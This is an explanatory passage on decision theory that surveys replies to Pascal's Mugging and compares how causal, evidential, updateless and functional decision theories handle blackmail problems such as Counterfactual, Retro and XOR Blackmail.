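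Yudkowsky prefers to treat the gap in the sky as a sign that the agent's prior was wrong, and to start again. The mugger can fairly reply that if seeing the gap would make her take his story seriously, and no experience can raise its odds by more than a factor of 1 followed by 10²⁶ zeros, then she must already give it at least one chance in that number. Multiplied by a large enough promise, that probability is enough to make her pay now, without seeing any gap. Yudkowsky admits that refusing at this point is incoherent, but defends it as the incoherence of a mind with limited computing power. A mathematician may give a theorem a probability of 50%, then see a lemma that makes it obvious and realise that her axioms had implied it all along. He says the mugger must likewise show the agent the evidence rather than ask her to imagine it.

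This describes sensible human behaviour well. It is weaker as a defence of the penalty, because an agent with unlimited computing power could not use the excuse and would still be a Muggle. Yudkowsky called the proposal recent and weak, and described the problem as "semi-open", which he later changed to "wide-open". The 2017 *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* calls the penalty "a crude hack", arguing that its supporters treat the utilities as fixed and alter the probabilities to get the answer they want. It also recommends refusing the bare request and paying once the sky opens, but its reason is that people who pay on request attract muggers. One commenter answered that without a leverage penalty this reason is negligible, since the tiny chance of saving a googolplex of lives outweighs any number of ordinary swindles.

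### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan leave the tiny probability and the enormous reward as they are and look at what else might happen. A stranger in their dialogue points to the other figures in the alley. One of them might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he turned the mugger down. Pascal had not considered this, but he sees no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's keeping his word. If both have a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, and the wallet is worth one day, the calculation becomes:

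| | Expected days from the mugger | Expected days from the other figure | Cost of the wallet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100 | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| Refuse | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The argument is modelled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which sets one imagined god against another. Hiller and Hasan say that the mugger tricks Pascal by making a remote possibility "salient" (included in Pascal's calculation) on only one side of the choice. Pascal may ignore it if he finds an equally likely and equally valuable possibility on the other side that he had left out. If a series of possibilities becomes salient, he needs to match each one with a counterpart.

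On this account, a small probability is never by itself a reason to ignore something. For example, the mugger might be about to knock Pascal out, and he points out that Pascal could divide this danger into a vast number of extremely unlikely blows, each at a slightly different instant. But stepping back makes every one of those blows less likely and nothing comparable more likely, so Pascal steps back. Pascal also counts the slight harm his car's emissions may do, because they are more likely to make the world worse than better.

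Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of reply in his 2007 post, because it requires the two possibilities to cancel exactly. *Pascal's Muggle* adds that the mugger's words would upset the balance. Even if saving and killing a vast number of people were equally probable before he spoke, the probability of his saying "save" would hardly be exactly the same under both hypotheses.

Hiller and Hasan answer that the mugger's offer is evidence against his having powers, since someone with unlimited powers would hardly bother with Pascal's wallet, but a swindler would. Suppose that one in a thousand powerless strangers would make this offer, but only one in a million strangers with real powers would. Then hearing the offer makes it about a thousand times less likely that the mugger has powers. This is a good reason to doubt his honesty, but it doesn't restore the symmetry, because Pascal has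 to compare a being who rewards payment with a being who rewards refusal, and both have powers. Hearing the offer may make both a thousand times less likely and still leave the first slightly more likely than the second. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* saw no reason to think that the offer favours the mugger's story enough over others, such as that he is an evil tempter, but if utility has no limit, any difference in probability is enough.

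Hiller and Hasan's better answer is that some possibilities may be likelier than others, but nothing in Pascal's position gives him a reason to value either side more. They concede that if the totals did differ, he might have to accept the offer. Their argument therefore has to move from having no reason to favour one side to treating the two as exactly equal, a step many philosophers distrust. A further problem arises if there are infinitely many remote possibilities on each side, each worth one expected day. If Pascal matches the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on, everything cancels. If he instead sets aside the first possibility on the paying side and matches that side's second with the other side's first, its third with the other's second, and so on, one day is left over in favour of paying. To rely on cancellation, he would have to say why the first way of matching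 is correct.

### A ceiling on utility

With a bounded utility function, as de Blanc suggests, the agent can still believe whatever the evidence supports, including the equations about dark energy. If no outcome can be more than M units better than the present state of things, a probability p of the mugger's reward is worth at most p × M. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of an agent whose limit is 20 billion units and who is asked to give up 20. If she thinks the mugger has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of delivering, his promise is worth at most 0.00002 units to her. He would have to persuade her that the chance was better than one in a billion. To resist threats, she also needs a lower limit, so that no number of deaths can count for more than a fixed amount.

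A hard cut-off has an odd consequence. The essay imagines an immortal agent who reaches the limit after a million years and then starves, since nothing she could do would be better than anything else. A smooth ceiling avoids this. A commenter under *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, another LessWrong post, sketched one, which in simplified form gives n saved lives a utility of

U(n) = M × tanh(n ÷ M)

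The function tanh rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off towards 1. With M set at one trillion, it gives these values:

| Lives saved | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | about 762 billion |
| 10 trillion | about 4,000 short of a trillion |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 | a trillion, for all practical purposes |

The agent always values additional lives at least slightly. If both outcomes were certain, she would still cure 1,000,001 people of cancer rather than cure 1,000,000 and receive a dollar. The ceiling on her utility affects her choices only when she must weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

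Suppose an agent's utility is capped at the value of saving a trillion lives, and she gives Yudkowsky's stranger one chance in a quadrillion of telling the truth. Paying him five dollars is worth at most a thousandth of a life. If bednets save one life for $2,000, as in Wilkinson's example, five dollars' worth saves a four-hundredth of a life on average, so she should buy bednets instead. But if her cap were a quadrillion lives, paying the stranger would be worth up to a whole life, and she should pay. A cap always limits what the mugger can get from her, but it gives her reason to refuse only if it is low enough given how unlikely she thinks his claim is.

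A lower ceiling protects her better but makes her indifferent to more of what happens. In the table, going from 10 trillion lives to 20 trillion adds only about 4,000 units, as much as saving the first 4,000 people did. If the 10 trillion were already safe, she would refuse to double their number at a one in 100 million risk of losing them all, because that risk lowers her expected utility by about 10,000 units. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and the chain of trades in their paper shows why it is hard to avoid without becoming reckless.

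The essay notes that a body can feel only so much pleasure at one moment and that a human life is finite, so a limit on the value of one's own future is easy to accept, which helps Bostrom's Pascal. A limit on the value of saving other people is harder to accept, because the importance of rescuing someone would then depend on how many others were already doing well. It is also unclear how anyone should choose the limit. An agent who sets it just low enough to send the mugger away is in the same position as Hiller and Hasan's Pascal with his adjustable formula.

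### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Many people would say they refuse because the chance is too small to bother with. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton turned this into a rule that one should discount small probabilities "down to zero before maximizing expected utility", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*. He named the rule after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed something similar in 1714 for the St Petersburg gamble.

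A rule for ignoring small probabilities needs a threshold, and *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to find one that isn't arbitrary. Expected utility is a good guide partly because the average result tends to approach the expected one over many gambles. This doesn't happen with gambles as unlikely to be won as the mugger's. Someone who accepted a one-in-a-sextillion gamble every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion gambles and have about two chances in a trillion of ever winning. The post therefore suggests ignoring any possibility expected to happen less than once in a lifetime.

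| | Attempts in a lifetime | Chance of success each time | Expected successes | Utility under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 in 3 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B (astronomical prize) | 333 | 1 in 100 trillion | about 3 trillionths | 0 |
| C | 200 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 4,000 |

The agent chooses C, and increasing the prize for B makes no difference.

The post concedes that a threshold of one expected occurrence is too high, since most people will never need their seat belt. Any lower threshold brings back the problem of choosing the number that gives the desired answer. Decisions also change abruptly at the threshold. A commenter imagines someone with an 80-year life who ignores a catastrophe that happens on average every 80.01 years. If it happened every 79.99 years, preventing it could become the whole purpose of her life. Phasing the discount in gradually doesn't help much when the stakes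 are enormous, because they dominate the decision as soon as they receive any appreciable weight.

A deeper problem is that the verdict depends on how one divides up the outcomes, even when the facts are the same. Another commenter supposes that an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Each disease considered singly falls below the threshold, so the diet counts as fine, but if the risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one disease is 63%.

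Dividing up time has the same effect. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road in the UK without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who ignores that risk once a day for 80 years has about a one-in-five chance of injury. One reply is that the threshold should apply to a lifetime's habit rather than a single crossing. That seems right for roads, and it still rules out paying the mugger, because even a lifetime of paying muggers would almost certainly never bring the promised reward. But it leaves open whether the threshold should apply to each person or to the whole population. If everyone on Earth ran a one-in-a-billion risk of death, each person might reasonably ignore it, although about eight people would be likely to die. *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* accepts that discounting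 for individuals can give different results from discounting for the population, and uses this difference to answer another puzzle in ethics.

When outcomes vary continuously, as amounts of rainfall do, each exact outcome has a probability of zero, so a simple probability threshold would exclude them all. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes grouping neighbouring outcomes until each group is probable enough to count. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any rule for grouping them either brings back verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or produces circular preferences.

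Someone who ignores small probabilities is also easy to exploit. A commenter under *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* describes an Inverse Lottery with 10,000 tickets. Every ticket holder receives a dollar, except for one chosen at random, who must pay $20,000. If the players treat a one in 10,000 chance as zero, each will expect a free dollar, and the organiser will make $10,001 every time.

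The lottery works on people who neglect a loss. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that the rule also conflicts with two standard axioms. Continuity requires, roughly, that a small enough change in the probabilities does not overturn a strict preference. Independence requires that if A is better than B, a given chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided that what happens otherwise is the same in both cases. Breaking these axioms exposes an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to her but together leave her worse off.

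Suppose an agent ignores any chance of one in 1,000 or less. Ticket A gives a one-in-500 chance of a million dollars, and ticket B pays $100 for certain. She prefers A, which has an expected value of $2,000. Now a dealer tells her that she will receive ticket A if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Her chance of the million is now only one in 1,000, so she ignores it and pays the dealer a dollar to replace A with B. If the coin lands tails, she has wasted the dollar. If it lands heads, she holds B, prefers A again, and pays another dollar to swap back. Either way, she ends up with less than if she had kept the original arrangement.

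She could avoid the loss by foreseeing the second trade and declining the first. Kosonen considers various ways of avoiding exploitation but still concludes that the money pump for Independence makes it less plausible that we should discount small probabilities. The argument works for any threshold, since the dealer can always design a ticket so that the coin toss lowers its chance of winning from just above the threshold to just below it.

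### A threat that might well come true

None of these replies would help against a credible threat of ordinary probability. Suppose Alice threatens to press the button that destroys Bob's $10,000 unless he gives her $1,000, and Bob thinks there is an even chance she will do it if he refuses. Refusing costs him $5,000 in expectation.

The leverage penalty doesn't apply, because only Bob's money is at stake and he isn't in the improbable position of affecting a vast number of people. The many-muggers reply fails too. Bob can imagine someone who would ruin him for paying, but he has no reason to think that person is nearly as likely as Alice. A loss of $10,000 is far below any plausible limit on utility, and any threshold that let Bob ignore a probability of one half would leave him unable to make decisions. If he should still refuse, he needs some other reason, such as that being known to refuse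 might make people less likely to threaten him.

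## The view that each act should be judged in the situation at hand

If Alice has already threatened Bob and nobody else will ever hear about it, both standard decision theories, causal (CDT) and evidential (EDT), recommend that he pay, because the $1,000 she demands is less than the $5,000 he expects to lose by refusing. He may wish he were the kind of person whom nobody threatens, but both theories evaluate an act given what the agent knows when he chooses, and Bob knows that Alice has made her threat.

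The two theories differ in a single term. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, sort the facts that matter into those that an act A cannot influence, K, and those that it can, C. The value of the act is then a sum over all the combinations of K and C:

EDT: Σ P(K | A) × P(C | K, A) × U(K, C, A)

CDT: Σ P(K) × P(C | K, A) × U(K, C, A)

In Newcomb's problem, K includes whether the opaque box is full, and only EDT makes the probability that it is full depend on the act being considered.

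Under either theory, all these probabilities also depend on what the agent has observed, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli make explicit in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023). What she has observed sometimes removes the disagreement between the theories. If both boxes are transparent, she can see whether the million is there, so leaving the $1,000 behind would give her no further evidence about it. Both theories then recommend taking both boxes.

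### Paying once the virus is out

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a threat called Counterfactual Blackmail that works only on targets who reason in this way. The target is an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher known for her honesty obtains its source code and can therefore predict perfectly what it will do. She has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and it can be stopped only if the agent wires her $100 million in that time. She dislikes risk and will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

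| | Agent | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| No release | no change | no change |
| Release, and the agent pays | loses $100 million | gains $100 million |
| Release, and the agent refuses | loses at least $150 million | loses at least $150 million |

Suppose the agent receives a message proving that the virus is out. CDT treats the release as a past event that no act can influence, so the agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. EDT also recommends paying, because the agent has already seen that the virus is out, so refusing cannot be evidence that it isn't. The researcher releases the virus because she can predict from the agent's code that it will pay. If the agent had been certain to refuse, she would not have released the virus, and the agent would have lost nothing.

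Yudkowsky and Soares describe a smaller version, Mechanical Blackmail, in which the demand is $1,000 and the threatened damage is $1,000,000. They point out that followers of either theory would gladly pay in advance for a way to commit themselves to refusing.

### Why a causal agent does not repair itself

CDT recommends that an agent correct this weakness if it can rewrite its own code before the researcher obtains a copy, because she will then read the new code and not release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that, at any time t, a causal agent has reason to turn itself into one that always does what would have had the best effects as judged from t. The new agent will resist every blackmailer whose prediction depends on something she learns after t.

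Soares and Fallenstein designed a second case, Retro Blackmail, to get around this protection. The researcher already holds the agent's original code. The agent knows this, and gets a chance to rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows about that chance too, so she has to predict from the old code whether the agent will use it. Let q be the probability, as the agent sees it, that she will release the virus. A causal agent then reasons as follows:

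1. The researcher consults only the old code. Nothing the agent does to itself now can change that copy or what she infers from it, so q is the same whether or not the agent rewrites itself.
2. If it rewrites itself so that it will refuse, its expected loss is q × $150 million.
3. If it leaves itself alone, it will pay when the time comes, and its expected loss is q × $100 million.
4. The rewrite therefore costs q × $50 million, and the agent decides against it.

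The researcher can find this argument in the agent's old code. She predicts that the agent will not modify itself and will pay, so she releases the virus.

An agent that foresees this will set q at 1. It should then be willing to give up almost $50 million to avoid the rewrite, and Soares and Fallenstein give the figure of $49 million. An earlier opportunity, even before the theft, would not help either if the researcher will work from the code the agent started with, because the agent's choices come too late to affect that code. A programmer who follows CDT would write a refusal into the original code, since her choice does affect what the researcher later reads.

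Soares and Fallenstein find the same reversal when an agent is about to face a copy of itself in the twins' problem. Before the copying, a causal agent would bind itself to cooperate, because both copies would inherit the commitment. Afterwards it would not, even though it wants the same things, because each copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own.

### The causal defence

Many causal decision theorists accept all of this and still think that the agent should pay. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz illustrates this with a much smaller demand. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it came out, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting her but not infallible. She is certain that she will never be in such a position again, so refusing would not discourage future blackmailers.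 Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. The victim would have been better off if nobody had blackmailed her, but she cannot choose that now. Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection to people with the opposite intuition, since neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

Anyone who thinks paying is rational has to explain why people who pay end up poorer. The usual explanation is that some situations reward irrationality. The philosopher James Joyce used this explanation to defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It seems to fit blackmail even better, because blackmailers look for people who will respond sensibly to a threat.

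Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one can say this in defence of any theory that does badly. They imagine a rule of always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet, which would do well if a predictor rewarded people for following it. That predictor is unfair to people who use other rules, because she rewards people for how they decide. The researcher with the virus cares only whether the agent will pay, not how it decides.

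This makes it hard to complain that the blackmailer is discriminating against rational agents. But Schwarz also questions whether people who pay do worse, because the answer depends on which people one compares. Suppose the researcher sometimes makes mistakes, and releases the virus against 99% of agents who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse.

| | Average loss, all agents | Loss once the virus is out |
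|---|---|---|
| Agents who would pay | $99 million | $100 million |
| Agents who would refuse | $1.5 million | $150 million |

An engineer deciding what kind of agent to build should care about the average over all agents, and Schwarz agrees that this average is reasonable to measure. But an agent that has just received the message is in a different position, and it will lose $50 million more if it refuses than if it pays.

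Schwarz also thinks that people can deter blackmailers by having different preferences, without adopting a new decision theory. In his example, Donald would rather be disgraced along with his blackmailer than give in to her. Refusing then has the effects Donald likes best, so CDT recommends it, and a blackmailer who knows his preferences will choose another victim. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have given people pride and vengefulness for this kind of reason. That seems plausible, but such feelings protect only those who already have them. A selfish causal agent offered the chance to become proud in the middle of Retro Blackmail would refuse for the same reason that it refused the rewrite.

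Causal decision theorists can also treat binding oneself and refusing as separate acts with different effects. If Bob locks his money away on Monday and tells Alice, she has no reason to threaten him, so he should do that. If he doesn't, and she threatens him on Tuesday, refusing won't undo the threat, so he should pay. If he had no way to bind himself, he is unlucky but not irrational.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophers Burgess and Joyce both accept that rational agents may be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of rational choice has a serious fault if it advises people to stop following it as soon as they can. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tries to reconcile the two sides. On its account, a policy of never paying can be rational, and so can paying in a particular case, as long as the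 payment doesn't encourage more blackmail. The two judgements are consistent because one is about a policy and the other about an act. But an agent with a day to stop the virus still needs to know which judgement to act on.

### A letter about termites

Soares and Fallenstein use Evidential Blackmail to illustrate a further weakness of EDT that CDT does not share. A stock-trading agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will force out the head of a company it has invested in, which would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million if it received a certain message. She sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would not pay. The message explains this procedure and asks for the money.

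Most later discussions use a simpler version called XOR Blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of two". As Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true. He writes to ask her for $1,000 and says he has sent the letter only because exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay.

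Let p be the probability of termites. There are four possible cases:

| | Termites (probability p) | No termites (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| She is someone who would pay | no letter; loses $1,000,000 | letter; loses $1,000 |
| She is someone who would refuse | letter; loses $1,000,000 | no letter; loses nothing |

The expected losses are:

Payer: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Refuser: p × $1,000,000

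A payer therefore expects to lose (1 − p) × $1,000 more than a refuser. If p is 1%, the payer expects to lose $10,990 and the refuser $10,000. In the stock-market version, the payer expects to lose $100.2 million and the refuser $0.6 million. Being willing to pay does not make termites or scandals less likely.

Yet under EDT she should pay when the letter comes. Once she has the letter, she can be certain that her house is sound if she pays and infested if she refuses. She would much rather learn that she is about to lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. A predictor who knows that she follows EDT can collect $1,000 from her whenever her house is sound.

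Under CDT she should refuse. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, express the reason in a notation where "do" means changing the act while leaving everything it does not cause as it was:

P(termites | do(pay)) = P(termites | do(refuse)) = P(termites)

Paying wastes $1,000 whether or not there are termites. A causal decision theorist who knows that she will refuse can infer from the letter that her house is infested, but sending the money would only add to her losses.

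In *Termite dilemma*, a LessWrong page, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail. The predictor did not put the termites there and does not offer to remove them. He also does not commit himself to harming her if she refuses, so he makes no threat on the usual definition. Instead, he exploits her readiness to pay for good news by controlling when the news arrives.

### The evidential defence

Defenders of EDT have two older ways of avoiding unwelcome verdicts, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that neither works here. According to Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", an agent who knows her own desires often already has all the evidence that her act could give her. But the letter links the termites directly to what the woman does, so she pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. Richard Jeffrey's requirement, known as ratification, is that an agent should still prefer an act on the assumption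 that she is going to choose it. Paying passes this test, since a woman who knows that she will pay still thinks that refusing would mean termites.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, offers a more fundamental answer in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Decisions are not about changing the world*, he argues that people who deliberate should see themselves as choosing between worlds that differ in their past as well as their future. The passage is about choice in general, but it is easy to apply to the letter. If the predictor is infallible and the letter has arrived, either the house was sound all along and she pays, or it was infested all along and she refuses. Most people would like to choose the history in which the house is sound and she keeps her $1,000, but in that history she never received a letter.

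An evidential decision theorist can also point out that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay are $999,000 better off than those who refuse. This looks very similar to the causal decision theorist's argument for paying once the virus is out, since both consider only people who have already received the message. But paying the researcher stops the virus, while paying the predictor does nothing to the house. The two theories disagree about whether that difference matters, so the comparison won't persuade anyone who has already taken a side.

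The evidential answer is more awkward because EDT would have advised the woman differently the day before the letter arrived. At that point, her being disposed to refuse any such letter is no evidence about termites, and it saves her (1 − p) × $1,000 in expectation. EDT therefore recommends that she bind herself to refuse, and even that she pay up to that amount for the means to do so. Once the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying the blackmailer. An evidential decision theorist must accept the same kind of inconsistency over time that Burgess and Joyce accept on behalf of CDT.

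David Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" and treats the ostrich as rational. Ahmed replied in 2021, as Isaacs and Levinstein report, that a real ostrich would tamper with her own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that made everything seem wonderful. EDT does not recommend the pill, since taking it is no evidence that things are going well. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but think XOR Blackmail still supports Lewis's charge.

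They believe that another case, which needs no predictor, supports it more strongly. Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John (heads) or torture him (tails). He then goes through two rounds, and his captors erase his memory after the first. In each round, a light flashes green to indicate heads or red to indicate tails, and it is right 90% of the time. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light flash red in any later round. He knows that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees red and cannot tell which round it is.

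If John is someone who doesn't pay, the chance that he will be tortured is 90%. If he does pay, both flashes may have been red, in which case the second adds no information and the chance is still 90%. Or the first may have been green and the second red, in which case they cancel out as evidence and the chance is 50%. He can't rule out either sequence, so his overall estimate is between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though paying only makes the light less reliable.

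This is a bad way to spend a dollar. But the argument depends on what someone who has lost track of time should believe, which philosophers also dispute. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that, on one view, John learns only that he sees red at least once, so paying gives him no better news than refusing. XOR Blackmail avoids that dispute but requires a predictor that nobody is likely to meet.

### An extortioner with no contact

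Suppose now that Alice has no contact with Bob. She controls something he values at $10,000, and he believes she will destroy it unless he gives up $1,000 for some purpose of hers. CDT treats her decision as a fact he cannot influence. Paying would cost him $1,000 without changing what she does, so he should refuse, even if he is certain that she exists and means to punish him.

Supporters of CDT can count this protection against extortion in its favour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that the theory's greatest appeal is that choosing an act for any reason other than its effects seems bizarre, and paying someone who will never know about it is a good example. But the protection may fail if Bob thinks he might be a simulated copy that Alice is running and watching. His payment might then affect what she does, and a causal decision theorist would have to weigh that possibility like any other.

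EDT gives Bob no general protection of this kind. With the virus, the agent had already seen the release, so its choice gave it no evidence about whether the researcher would strike. Bob has not seen what Alice does, so his choice could be evidence about it, just as one twin's choice is evidence about the other's. If he is sure that she spares people who pay, EDT recommends paying if refusing would lead him to put the chance of punishment above one in ten. He may well doubt that his decision is such strong evidence about a stranger. That doubt would give him a good reason to refuse, but it depends on his beliefs about Alice, and with different beliefs EDT would require him to pay.

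## The view that policies should be judged, not single acts

A CDT agent pays once the virus is out, and an EDT agent pays when the letter about termites arrives. Either would have paid beforehand to guarantee that she would refuse. Some theorists conclude that an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do. David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing by general policy, and Wei Dai's 2009 LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* introduced updateless decision theory (UDT).

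Soares and Fallenstein find two ideas in UDT. One is that an agent should use her prior to choose a policy and then follow it whatever she observes. The other is that her choice determines what her decision procedure does everywhere, including inside a copy of her or a predictor's model of her. An agent can accept either idea without the other, but she needs both against some blackmailers.

### Choosing before looking

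People usually look at the evidence, revise their probabilities and then pick the best act. Under UDT, an agent goes back to the probabilities she had before the evidence came in and gives every policy a value:

value(policy) = Σ P(outcome if her procedure's output is this policy) × U(outcome)

P is her prior, so the sum includes outcomes she has since ruled out. She finds the policy with the highest value, checks which act it assigns to her actual observation, and performs that act.

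Judging policies instead of single acts usually leads to the same choices. The best policy for umbrellas is to take one if it is raining, and someone who follows it still checks the weather before deciding. In the virus case, the choices can differ. Judged by the prior, a policy of paying costs the agent $100 million and a policy of refusing costs nothing. The agent therefore adopts the policy of refusing, and it still refuses if a message later proves that the virus is out.

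Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent cannot lose by choosing policies, because responding to each observation in the ordinary way is itself a policy she could choose. This is correct on average across everything she once thought possible, weighted by her prior. But she may not do better in the situation she is actually in, and critics of the view mostly think only that situation matters.

### Two calculators

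The second idea needs to explain how one decision can settle another without causing it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one show 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too. No signal passes between them, and they may have different designs, but they agree because they compute the same function. The agreement doesn't need a shared history either, since two civilisations at opposite ends of the universe could each discover arithmetic. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink only by coincidence, buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

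A decision procedure is also a function, which takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. A psychological twin runs the same function as the agent, and a good predictor has a model of it, so their outputs match the agent's as the calculators' outputs match each other. Such decisions are linked, or "subjunctively dependent" in the paper's term. The link can be imperfect. A calculator sometimes fails, and the forecasts of a predictor who is right 99% of the time still mostly follow what the agent will do.

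An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave one output or another, with everything that depends on that output changing too. She therefore cooperates with her twin, as an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would. The two theories disagree when a correlation does not come from this kind of dependence. In an old and rather artificial example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, since whether she has the lesion does not depend on what her decision procedure outputs.

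Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by imagining that a causal decision theorist is offered two binding commitments. One is to take a single box in Newcomb's problem, made before the predictor's forecast, and the other is to give up smoking, made before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first because it causes the predictor to fill the box, but decline the second because it does nothing for her health. So the two cases differ even by her standards, although their payoff tables look alike.

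FDT's formula is easiest to read beside the one for CDT. E[U | …] stands for expected utility on the supposition after the bar, a is an act and x is what the agent has observed:

CDT: choose the a with the highest E[U | do(act = a), observation = x]

FDT: choose the a with the highest E[U | do(output of her procedure given x = a)]

The "do" in the first formula works as it did in the termite case, but in the second it changes the output and whatever is linked to it. Under CDT, the observation restricts the agent to worlds in which she would have seen x, whereas under FDT it only identifies which output to set, and she may then imagine worlds in which she never sees x.

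Yudkowsky and Soares use this formula for simplicity. They prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in UDT, though as far as they can tell the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. MacDermott and colleagues similarly describe FDT as a modified CDT in which the agent chooses a decision rule without conditioning on her observations and counts logical consequences among the rule's effects.

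### What happens when the letter comes

In Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She is a perfect predictor and runs it only if she expects the target to pay, and a letter then tells the target what has happened. A target who follows FDT and is holding the letter reasons as follows:

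1. She sets the output of her procedure for the case in which a letter arrives. She leaves its output for other cases alone.
2. First she sets that output to "pay". The blackmailer's model of her gives the same output, so the blackmailer expects payment and runs the program. The letter arrives and the target loses $1,000.
3. Then she sets it to "refuse". The blackmailer's model now refuses too, so the program never runs and no letter arrives. The target loses nothing.
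4. Losing nothing is better than losing $1,000, so she refuses.

The third step looks odd because she imagines a world without the letter while she is holding it. But with a perfect predictor, someone who reasons this way never receives the letter, because the blackmailer goes through the same steps and looks for another victim.

Fallible predictors make the case more realistic and the reasoning harder to accept. Suppose the blackmailer mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the target should refuse even when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake about her and that the program will run. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and she should pay. (The paper prints the second rate as 0.011%, which does not fit its other figures.) If the blackmailer always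 threatens people who would pay, the general rule is to refuse when

share of refusers threatened by mistake < demand ÷ damage

FDT therefore sometimes recommends giving in. Alice demanded $1,000, one-fifth of the $5,000 Bob expected to lose by refusing. If she tries to target people who will pay and wrongly threatens fewer than one in five refusers, Bob should refuse. If she threatens everybody alike, a policy of refusing prevents no threats, so he should pay under FDT, just as under CDT. The researcher with the virus demands $100 million to prevent a loss of $150 million, so an agent should refuse her even if she wrongly targets over half of all refusers.

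### Which idea does which work

An agent that chooses policies but counts only their causal effects can resist the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail. If it considers its policy from a time before she obtains the code, the policy affects what she will read there, so refusing is better.

In Retro Blackmail, the blackmailer bases her forecast on the agent's original code, so a policy of refusing has no causal effect on it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that judges policies by their causal effects will still pay. To refuse, it must also recognize that the original code and the present agent run the same procedure and so reach the same conclusion.

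The second idea is not enough by itself either. An agent that accepts it but still updates on what it sees will cooperate with a twin. But it will pay once the virus is out, because the virus is then out in every world the agent considers, and paying costs less than the crash. The table shows the four combinations. In the last column, the agent has no chance to rewrite itself before the virus is released.

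| What the agent evaluates | Twins | Counterfactual Blackmail | Retro Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, by their causal effects | defects | pays | pays |
| Policies, by their causal effects | defects | refuses | pays |
| Acts, with linked decisions | cooperates | pays | pays |
| Policies, with linked decisions | cooperates | refuses | refuses |

### Acting as one would have committed to act

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for the view and illustrate them with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He cannot make her pay, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she follows CDT or EDT, she would have no reason to pay once she was safe. The driver can tell, so he leaves her to die. If she follows FDT, she would pay, so he takes her to the city and she lives.

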